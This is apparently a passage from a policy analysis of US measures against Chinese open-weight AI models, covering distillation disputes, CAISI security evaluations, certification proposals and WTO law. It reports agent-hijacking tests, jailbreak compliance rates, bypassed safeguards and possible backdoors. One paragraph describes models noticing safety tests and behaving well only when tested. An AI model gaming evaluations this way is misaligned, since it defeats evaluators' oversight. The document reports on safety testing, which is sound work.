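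The committees' fifth finding is that the risks are growing. They cite the hacking abilities of Zhipu's newest model, and research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attack is evidence that publishing a capable model can be dangerous, but not that using one for customer service, as Airbnb does, is dangerous. An American ban on commercial use would not have stopped the attacker.

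The 12 recommendations fall under five headings: building American alternatives, finding out which models are in use, sharing information about threats, penalising those who copy models illicitly, and setting lasting rules with allies. Besides the AI bill of materials, the chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from and regular government evaluations of Chinese models. They urged President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A separate bill in Congress would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

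The chairmen's proposed bar on Chinese models in federal work would allow narrow waivers. Their proposed rule for critical infrastructure would restrict the commercial market, because private companies own much of the country's power and communications networks. None of the recommendations described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Bot Mutiny and Smalley, 2026) would stop Airbnb or DoorDash from using Chinese models for customer service. For companies like these, the committees propose only disclosure, testing and better American competition.

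### The dispute over distillation

Much of the case for punishing Chinese developers rests on the charge that they copied American models. In 2025, the House's China committee said DeepSeek had probably used unlawful distillation, relying partly on testimony from OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat*. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, so it had a commercial reason to make the accusation, but it was also in a good position to know because it could see how customers used its service. Google and Anthropic have since published similar findings, according to The Edge Singapore.

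In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of exploiting American models and promised a crackdown (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name in a cable, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*.

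The dispute became much sharper after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to create it. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, but that denial doesn't rule out some training on an American model's answers.

The timing gives some reason to doubt that Fable explains most of K3's ability. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, then its newest model, in mid-June because of the US export order, and K3 came out a month later. Moonshot had probably done much of K3's training before K3 could have learned anything from Fable 5. But developers often use another model's answers late in training, when a fairly small amount of good data can make a large difference. The public evidence doesn't settle how much Fable contributed.

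On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory accusing six leading Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny. The agencies' support makes the charge more credible than when only competitors had made it, though the agencies may have relied partly on those competitors' records.

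According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's commerce ministry denied the accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models and defended distillation as widespread in both countries. The technique is common, and developers routinely use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

The Trump administration also accepts that some distillation is legitimate. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objects only to covert, large-scale copying. The disagreement is therefore about whether the copying was permitted and whether it was concealed. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) notes that distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build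 competing models. Breaking a contract is less serious than stealing a trade secret, and the administration would need a good argument that the copying was theft to justify the sanctions Bessent threatened.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The House committees mention another factor, citing a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese labs. If that figure is roughly right, Chinese developers, who are accused of stealing American help, get some of it through lawful purchases.

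New restrictions may provide better evidence of how much distillation mattered. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that its latest defences had cut the material others could extract from its models' reasoning by 90 to 99 percent. A month later, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported delays to Chinese models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.5. The delays fit the view that distillation mattered a great deal, but Washington had also just restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad, and either change could have caused them. The evidence for distillation would be stronger if Chinese developers regained access to computing while the defences held, and still fell behind.

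Even if the accusation of copying is entirely true, it is a weak reason to stop American companies from using the models. Airbnb pays Alibaba nothing for Qwen, so Alibaba would lose no revenue if a ban made Airbnb stop using it. A ban would also not undo any copying. Better defences at American labs, or penalties on the developers themselves, would address the problem more directly. The argument for a ban becomes stronger as Chinese developers start to charge large customers, because a ban would then deprive them of income from what they had copied.

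### Who wants restrictions and who would gain

Not all supporters of restrictions want a ban. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan and said that risks remain even when American companies run Chinese models on their own infrastructure. An August commentary from CNAS (2026) accepts that Chinese models pose a threat but argues that the most lasting answer is to go on the offensive against China's AI developers. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough China policy, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security for lower upfront costs, which, if true, means that voluntary guidance will achieve little.

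Companies that use the models say they have dealt with the main risks. Airbnb says it keeps data and operations separate and protected, and Thomson Reuters says it retrained Qwen to meet its own standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. These precautions reasonably address concerns about data and bias, but neither would reliably remove a hidden backdoor. Reuters reported in September that a federal website also used an Alibaba model, to help people search proposed regulations.

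David Sacks accuses the leading closed labs of wanting their open rivals removed. According to Zhou, he has also suggested that the labs' technical defences may make government action less urgent. The two views are consistent, because a lab that can protect its own models has less need of a law against its competitors.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, says in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the June order against Anthropic showed the government's willingness to remove America's best models from foreign use "arbitrarily and abruptly". His complaint concerned American exports, but it also bears on Chinese models, because a business that has watched the government take a hosted model offline has good reason to prefer weights that nobody can withdraw.

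China's commerce ministry, which called the DeepSeek order discriminatory, also accused Washington of undermining fair competition, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry attributed China's progress to long-term research and investment. The complaint about unfair competition is less persuasive because China's own rules make it so hard for American developers to enter its market. Zhou, who writes a newsletter on Chinese technology, is less critical of the American response and describes it as much narrower than a commercial ban. But Zhou expects some companies with government or regulated customers to reduce their use of Chinese models.

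Anthropic and OpenAI would probably gain from a ban, because nearly free Chinese models compete for revenue that the two companies need to pay for data centres and staff. But American open-weight developers might gain more. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year running a Chinese model, and could replace it with an American open-weight model for $150,000 or a closed one for $500,000. After a ban, it would choose the open-weight model if that were good enough. The closed labs would gain business only when it wasn't, which may be fairly often while the best American open-weight model ranks tenth.

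Nvidia has interests on both sides of the debate over banning Chinese models. It sells the chips that open models run on, but it also makes its own open model, Nemotron, and has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. A ban would reduce competition for Nemotron and Reflection AI.

A company's likely gain from a ban on Chinese models does not show that it is behind the proposals. Anthropic's chief executive has opposed a ban, even though his company would probably profit from one. Axios' unnamed source may be right that leading labs or their allies keep proposing a ban in private, but nobody has published those proposals.

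The politicians' motives are easier to judge because they state them openly. The House chairmen want to protect American networks and win customers for American open-weight developers. Their support for open models is hard to reconcile with Sacks's theory that closed labs are directing the campaign. It fits ordinary industrial policy, in which a government helps domestic firms compete with a subsidised foreign rival. The administration delayed the Entity List additions to avoid friction with Beijing, and in November Trump took a warm tone when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the day before the House report came out. Both suggest that the White House cares about relations with China at least as much as the security case or the interests of American labs.

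## Security tests, warnings and labels

A government agency can drive buyers away from an AI model without banning it. Suppose an agency reports that a model is easy to trick into leaking passwords. The report has no legal force, but insurers start asking their customers whether they use the model. A company's lawyers point out that if the model causes a breach, the victims can cite the report as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The purchasing staff will get little credit if a cheap model works well and most of the blame if it doesn't, so they choose another one.

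How much a buyer should infer from an official label depends on what the label describes. Some labels give only a model's origin, as would those required by the disclosure rule that the Treasury and the White House science office discussed in November 2026. A developer can't remove such a label by improving the model. A test result describes how one version behaved in one set-up, and it may be out of date when the next version appears. A legal status, such as a place on the Entity List, records a government's decision about a company. That decision may rest on secret evidence or on diplomacy, and may have nothing to do with how the company's models behave.

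Officials sometimes draw conclusions about a whole country from one test result. CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published on 30 September 2025, covered three models from one company, DeepSeek. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the result "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

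### What CAISI found

CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks, and one American model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether outsiders could hijack agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) by planting hostile instructions in the material the agents work with. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed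 to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI's later evaluations each covered fewer subjects.

| Published | Model | What CAISI measured | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
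| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Capability, political content | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1; heavily censored in Chinese |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the best American models; cheaper than its closest American rival on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | Capability, hijacking, refusals | About as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025; mixed results on security |
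| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot), tested with the UK | Hacking ability | Better than GLM-5.2, but well below the strongest American models |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | Hacking ability | The strongest open-weight model at hacking |

The political results depend heavily on the language of the prompt. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. An American company whose customers write in English would therefore see far fewer such answers than one that serves Chinese speakers.

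The hijacking results changed sharply in less than a year. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. A purchasing department that still relied on the 2025 figure for DeepSeek would badly misjudge GLM-5.2.

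GLM-5.2's refusals were less reliable. It turned down most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks in building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, covers 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running arbitrary code on the target, which K3 never did and the strongest models did for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had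 no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

A buyer learns little about the risk of using a model from tests of its hacking ability. A software company might even want a model that can write exploits, to find flaws in its own software. Hijacking is the more relevant risk for most companies, because an attacker can use a hijacked model to harm the business that uses it. But CAISI's two newest evaluations concentrate on hacking, and a cautious purchasing department may treat a finding about what attackers could do with a model as a warning against buying it.

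The main findings of these evaluations do not include a backdoor, although looking for backdoors is part of CAISI's job. The hidden behaviour in DeepSeek's weights that concerns the Department of Homeland Security remains possible, but there is no public example of it.

### The criticisms of CAISI's methods

Hartford objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the 2025 report blurs the difference between DeepSeek's app and a local copy of the weights. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the report as evidence of spying, because tests of hijacking and refusals don't measure where data goes. But the results are still relevant to local users, because a model that follows hostile instructions can do harm wherever it runs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, as an American host would.

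A better objection is that CAISI compares different kinds of product. In the GLM-5.2 security tests, the American models had all the protections that their developers add around them, such as separate filters that screen requests, while the Chinese models had only what their developers had trained into them. The comparison is accurate for a company that runs a Chinese model without added filters, but it overstates the risk for a company whose host adds them. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' outer protections so that refusals would not lower their scores. Each choice is sensible for its own test, but no member of the public could get both the American capability scores and the American security scores from the same product.

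CAISI based its cost results on few comparisons. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ruled out American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini is probably the closest substitute, but the result doesn't help a customer choosing between V4 Pro and a top American model at several times the price. CAISI also used the developers' list prices, which don't apply to a company that runs its own copy of V4 Pro.

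Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, found that most of CAISI's 2025 capability scores for DeepSeek were close to the company's own, but the scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, differed widely. CAISI now says that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and computing budget. CAISI's own scores also vary between reports, with GLM-5.2 scoring about 21 percent on the Chrome exploit benchmark in one and 24 percent in another two weeks later. A rule that depended on a difference of a few percentage points would therefore be arbitrary.

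CAISI has taken some precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and some of them were not public, so a developer could not have trained a model on their answers. V4 Pro performed about as well as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but only about as well as an eight-month-old one on CAISI's.

### What other testers found

Other testers' results on capability mostly agree with CAISI's. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 itself and placed it four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. On narrow hacking tasks, it judged GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also picked as the closest match.

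The testers' results are harder to reconcile on whether the gap is growing. UK AISI sees the gap narrowing from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe CAISI's V4 Pro results as showing a widening gap. Both may be right, because UK AISI's comparison covers only hacking, while CAISI's covers five fields, including mathematics and science.

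Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security research company Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multistage cyberattacks at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

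Anthropic's researchers were the most critical of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed them between 64 and 100 percent of the time but did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and its comparison has the same weakness as CAISI's, because a hosted service has protections that bare weights lack. The finding about GLM-5.3 is still plausible, since government testers had seen both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 help to build exploits.

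All such tests may become less reliable as models learn to recognise them. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went within months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models do. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model from any country could earn a good label it doesn't deserve if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

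### The tester's own interests

CAISI has a national interest in the results. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses CAISI's new name, the center's duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. The name changed after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports.

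CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese models. In 2026 it reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its nearest American rival and that a Zhipu model resisted every known hijacking attack. Neither finding fits Lutnick's description of foreign AI. The slant in 2025 came mostly from how officials presented the results.

There is little sign that these findings have driven private buyers away. The House committees still found Chinese models in wide use in November 2026, although use might have been higher without the warnings. The effect on government purchasing may be more direct. NIST says CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement for USAi, a government AI platform. A supplier could lose a sale there because of a poor test result, even without a ban.

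### An American company as a "supply chain risk"

In February 2026 the Pentagon designated the American developer Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

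The dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with Anthropic's product, but someone who saw only the label would probably assume that the software had a security flaw or that a foreign government had influence over the company. The Pentagon had a legitimate worry, since a military that depends on a supplier's model needs to know that the supplier won't restrict it during an operation. But it could have dealt with that by buying from another company, without attaching a warning that Anthropic's other customers would see.

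The Pentagon's behaviour also gives reason to doubt the label. Ferren and Nguyen note in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that it kept using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement. Officials credited a targeting system that incorporates Claude with cutting the time needed to select targets in Iran from days to minutes. Continued use suggests that officials didn't consider the software too dangerous to run, though it doesn't prove that they saw no danger, since replacing software takes time.

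The label on Anthropic harmed a leading American company, which is evidence against reading every such label as protectionism. The case also shows that a product's legal status may reveal little about the product itself. Anthropic could challenge its label in an American court on constitutional grounds, but a Chinese developer with no American operations would find that much harder. An unfounded label on a foreign company is therefore more likely to last.

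### The voluntary review of June 2026

Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. The government asks for access up to 30 days before a developer shares such a model with "other trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version with a 90-day review over worries that it would weaken American developers against China.

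The order creates no formal barrier to foreign models. According to K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026), it expressly rules out interpreting any of its provisions as authorizing mandatory licensing for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. An American company can therefore host a Chinese model that the federal government hasn't reviewed. The order doesn't require Chinese developers to give the NSA their unreleased models, and they are very unlikely to do so voluntarily.

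Even so, a voluntary review can turn into a label. If American models normally go through it and Chinese models don't, buyers may start to distrust unreviewed models. The White House moved further in this direction on 29 September, when it announced a voluntary safety agreement with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia. A bank could easily make participation a condition of purchase, and its Chinese suppliers would have no practical way to meet it.

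The review is also less voluntary for American developers than it looks. The Brennan Center points out that developers can apparently release a model over the testers' objections, but know they could face legal and financial retaliation. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models. The order had given Commerce only an advisory role in the new testing process.

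Nguyen says that only the developers of closed models can see the newest capabilities, so the government depends on their cooperation. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the government can test the model without asking but can no longer prevent its release. Testers have time between a model's launch and the publication of its weights only if the developer chooses to leave it, as Chinese developers did in recent releases. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the British and American testers published their results on 23 July. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to finish its own security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

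### If testing or approval became compulsory

Bills before Congress in December 2026 would require testing or approval. According to MacCarthy, several state laws and an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, also rely on review before release. The effect of such a law on a foreign developer would depend mainly on whom it regulates.

A law that required only developers to have their models tested would burden American companies more than their Chinese competitors, which is the opposite of protectionism. Regulators could threaten a Chinese company that sells a hosted service to Americans with the loss of those customers, but a Chinese company that only publishes free weights has little in the United States for them to fine.

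Congress could close this gap by forbidding anyone to offer an unapproved model in the United States. Hosts would then have to remove Chinese models until someone got them approved. If the developer had to apply, Moonshot would need to give American officials a model before release, and Beijing might object. If anyone could apply, perhaps nobody would bother for a free model, and it would disappear from American hosts even though no official had found fault with it. Companies that already had copies could keep running them unless the law also covered use.

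Derivative models would cause the same problem here as in the purchasing bans. A broad definition of a derivative would require Anysphere to seek approval for Composer 2, but a narrow one would let a company avoid the rule by training an unapproved model slightly further.

### MacCarthy's certificates

MacCarthy proposes a certification scheme as an alternative to bans. A neutral technical body would write standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would then test all models, American and Chinese, open and closed. Cloud companies, Hugging Face and other hosts could carry a foreign open-weight model only if it had passed.

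The standards would be the same for everyone, but the duty on hosts would apply only to foreign models because the government can punish an American developer directly and needs another way to reach a Chinese one. Hosts would therefore face paperwork and legal risk only when they carried foreign models, and some would stop carrying them. Requiring hosts to check every model for a certificate would remove this difference with little added burden.

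Making the tests themselves neutral would be harder, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If auditors tested the weights as published, a model could pass and an attacker could strip out its refusals the next day. Testing with the safeguards removed would measure the danger more accurately, but the most capable open-weight models would probably fail, while equally capable closed models could pass with their protections in place. This stricter method would apply equally to American open-weight models, though most of the models it excluded would be Chinese.

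The scheme would be easy for foreign developers to satisfy in one respect, because auditors could download the weights and test them without the developer's help, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. China's filing system would require an American company to have a Chinese subsidiary and submit to inspections, but Moonshot would not have to do the equivalent in the United States. Testing need not take long either. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, a short wait for a model several months behind the leaders. The think tank CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish risk assessments within 72 hours of major releases, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. That may be useful for a first warning, but it is probably too fast for a decision to exclude a model.

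A certificate would also cover less than buyers might assume. The three dangers in MacCarthy's plan do not include hijacking or political slant, and a backdoor would matter only if it contributed to one of the three.

MacCarthy doesn't say who would pay for the tests, and neither the developer of a free model nor any one of its hosts has much reason to volunteer. The government could pay, as it already does for CAISI's tests, and recover the money from the industry. Suppose auditors test 25 models a year at an invented cost of $5 million each, or $125 million in total. If American hosts process 1,000 trillion tokens a year, a charge of 12.5 cents per million tokens would cover it. In the earlier examples, the host of an open-weight model keeps 50 cents per million tokens and a closed developer keeps $5, so the charge would take a quarter of the host's margin but only 2.5 percent of the developer's.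 Basing the charge on revenue, or paying for the tests from general taxation, would be fairer to providers of cheap models.

Testing every derivative of a model would be impractical. The original model's certificate could also cover derivatives that differ only slightly from it, but a small amount of further training can remove safeguards. A workable rule would probably require new tests only for derivatives of the most dangerous models.

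If the government paid, it would probably ask CAISI to run or supervise the tests. CAISI has a duty to promote American dominance of standards, so it is not the neutral body that MacCarthy has in mind. Auditors paid by developers would have a reason to pass their clients. Whoever ran the scheme, a developer would need to see why its model had failed and be able to appeal, which the classified tests under the June order would not allow.

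## What trade law and US law permit

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so China would have to complain there on DeepSeek's behalf, and the United States on OpenAI's. A complaint against either country would have some good arguments but very little chance of changing anything. Companies and users can sue in national courts. This offers foreign developers little in China, where courts cannot strike down a regulation as unconstitutional, but American judges have already stopped one attempt to ban Chinese apps. A lawsuit in the United States could well defeat a broad ban on downloaded models, especially if the president imposed it without Congress.

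### Goods or services

The WTO has one agreement for goods and another for services, and its members have never settled which covers an AI model. The main duties in the goods agreement apply to every product. A member may not ban imported goods, or treat them worse than similar domestic ones, unless an exception applies. Under the services agreement, members make equivalent promises only for the sectors they choose to list, and can attach conditions.

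A hosted model looks like a service, since the provider runs it on its own computers and sends back the answer. IViR's *Artificial Intelligence and EU Trade Policy*, a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, concludes that trade law presumably covers cross-border digital services that use AI. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* argues that treating generative AI in general as a good is legally untenable. That seems right for a chatbot but is less convincing for downloaded weights, because the user keeps the file and the developer doesn't have to do anything more after publishing it. Weights on a disc would probably count as a good, and it would be odd if the same weights changed category because they were downloaded.

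For years, WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, without settling what that term covered. The agreement had lapsed by October 2026, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day meeting did not settle its future. A country could now try to put a tariff on foreign AI models, but a tariff set as a percentage of the price would raise nothing on a free download.

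The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade covers only goods. It requires compulsory product standards to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products, and to restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires. National security is one of the aims it lists. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests putting every model through the same safety tests, and a rule that did so would probably comply. If models are services, the nearest equivalent is the duties on domestic regulation. In the sectors it has listed, a government must apply its rules reasonably and impartially, and decide on applications within a reasonable time. The slow progress of Apple's filing in China might support a complaint about delay.

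### What the services agreement requires

Under the services agreement, a member must treat suppliers from all other members equally, whether or not it has listed the sector. An American rule that burdened Chinese models but not French ones would breach this duty unless an exception covered it. In listed sectors, a member must also provide market access, which rules out quotas and requirements that suppliers take a particular legal form, and national treatment, which forbids it to favour its own suppliers.

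Both countries listed computer services. China's list, from 2001, sets no limits on the remote supply of data processing as a computer service. But it also lists online data processing as a telecommunications service, for which China requires a joint venture with a Chinese partner. A chatbot could fit either description, and China would naturally choose the telecommunications one. The negotiators did not have such products in mind. According to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*, they considered cross-border supply insignificant in most service sectors, and about 30 percent of members' market access commitments on it contain no limits.

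In 2005, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled on Antigua and Barbuda's challenge to US laws against online betting. It held that the United States had promised, apparently by accident, to open its gambling market without limits, and that a ban on remote supply was the same as a quota of zero. The United States could defend the ban as a protection of public morals, but it lost because American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

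A foreign service can pass China's filing requirement, so the requirement is not a quota. But in practice foreign developers need a Chinese subsidiary to apply, so nobody can openly supply a public chatbot purely from abroad. The United States could call that a zero quota on remote supply. A host-liability rule is harder to challenge as a zero quota, because Chinese developers could still serve Americans directly even if every American host dropped their models. The part of the ruling about horse racing would be more useful to China, because a rule that spared the hosts of equally risky American models would have the same flaw as the betting laws.

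In 2009 the United States won a case against China over books, films and music. China had let only certain state-owned companies import them, and said it needed this rule to check their content. The Appellate Body accepted that China could protect public morals, but found that the government could do the checking itself without restricting who could import the products. The United States had not challenged the content review. The Appellate Body also read China's promise on distributing sound recordings to cover music sold over the internet, although China said it had meant only physical products.

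This ruling helps China more than the United States. The CAC reviews models itself, which is roughly what the Appellate Body recommended, so a panel (the experts who first hear a WTO case) would probably accept the review. The requirement to have a Chinese subsidiary is easier to challenge, since officials could test a model for forbidden content wherever the applicant was based. China would answer that it also needs someone within its jurisdiction to punish. The ruling suggests that, as a milder alternative to a host-liability rule, the US government could test Chinese models itself, as CAISI does, before making private hosts guarantee them.

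Trade law does little to limit bans on government purchases. The main WTO obligations on goods and services exclude what a government buys for its own use, and the separate agreement on government procurement binds only the members that joined it, which include the United States but not China. The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) praised such closed agreements because they give no benefits to countries that make no concessions. The DHS order against DeepSeek and the Pentagon's ban on using DeepSeek in contract work are therefore fairly safe from challenge under trade law. A rule against a contractor's private use of Chinese models would be harder to describe as government purchasing, and a rule covering privately owned power companies would not qualify.

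### Who judges a security claim

Both agreements let a member take any action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. The United States argues that these words leave the whole decision to the member, but WTO panels have disagreed.

The first WTO panel to rule on the national security exception, in 2019, heard Ukraine's complaint that Russia had restricted goods crossing Russian territory. The panel decided that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it, but otherwise left the judgement to Russia. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly qualified as an emergency. The United States still objected to the reasoning, which an American diplomat called "unpersuasive", according to the Washington Examiner's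 *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*.

On that approach, the United States would have trouble defending a host-liability rule only at the first step, where it would have to show an emergency in its relations with China. It could easily show a plausible connection between Chinese models and security, given the possibility of backdoors. China would face the same difficulty if it defended its filing system on security grounds, and would probably rely on public morals instead. Purchasing bans rarely need the security exception. If the Pentagon's ban did, the United States could also invoke a separate provision on supplies for the military, which requires no emergency.

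In 2022, a panel held that an emergency must be close to a breakdown in relations. The United States had required goods from Hong Kong to be labeled as originating in China, and defended this as a response to Beijing's suppression of the territory's freedoms. The panel found that relations between the United States and Hong Kong had not deteriorated that far.

The closest AI parallel is the proposal to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would amount to a compulsory origin label. Making hosts liable only for Chinese models would raise the same objection. To use the security exception, the administration would have to tell a panel that relations with China were near collapse, despite Trump's friendly meeting with Xi in November 2026. China's own rule that apps must name the model they use is easier to defend, since it covers Chinese and foreign models alike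 and needs no security exception. The exclusion for government buying would again cover a purchasing ban.

### Why a win may change nothing

A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal, and the ruling does not become binding until the appeal is over. But the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials argue that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to.

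The losing side can therefore suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. In January 2023, the United States did this with the ruling on Hong Kong labels. It did so again after a panel found in January 2026 that tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act broke several WTO rules (Jingyuan Zhou, *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, 2026). Third World Network reports that China complained about that appeal. China could use the same tactic if the United States won a case against China's filing system. China has joined an interim arrangement that sends appeals to arbitration, but the United States has not, so the arrangement does not cover disputes between the two countries.

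Even a final WTO ruling can only let the winner raise barriers of its own, not force the loser to change its law. Antigua successfully challenged US betting laws and won permission to withhold $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property, but the United States kept the laws. China could retaliate on a much larger scale, but it already does so without waiting for WTO permission.

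In March 2026 the United States proposed that members formally agree to stop panels from reviewing security claims. A panel would only note that a member had invoked the exception. The American paper describes litigation over security as futile, because no country would withdraw a measure it thought necessary for its safety. It also claims that many members share this view. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, however, describes the United States as largely alone in taking such a hard line.

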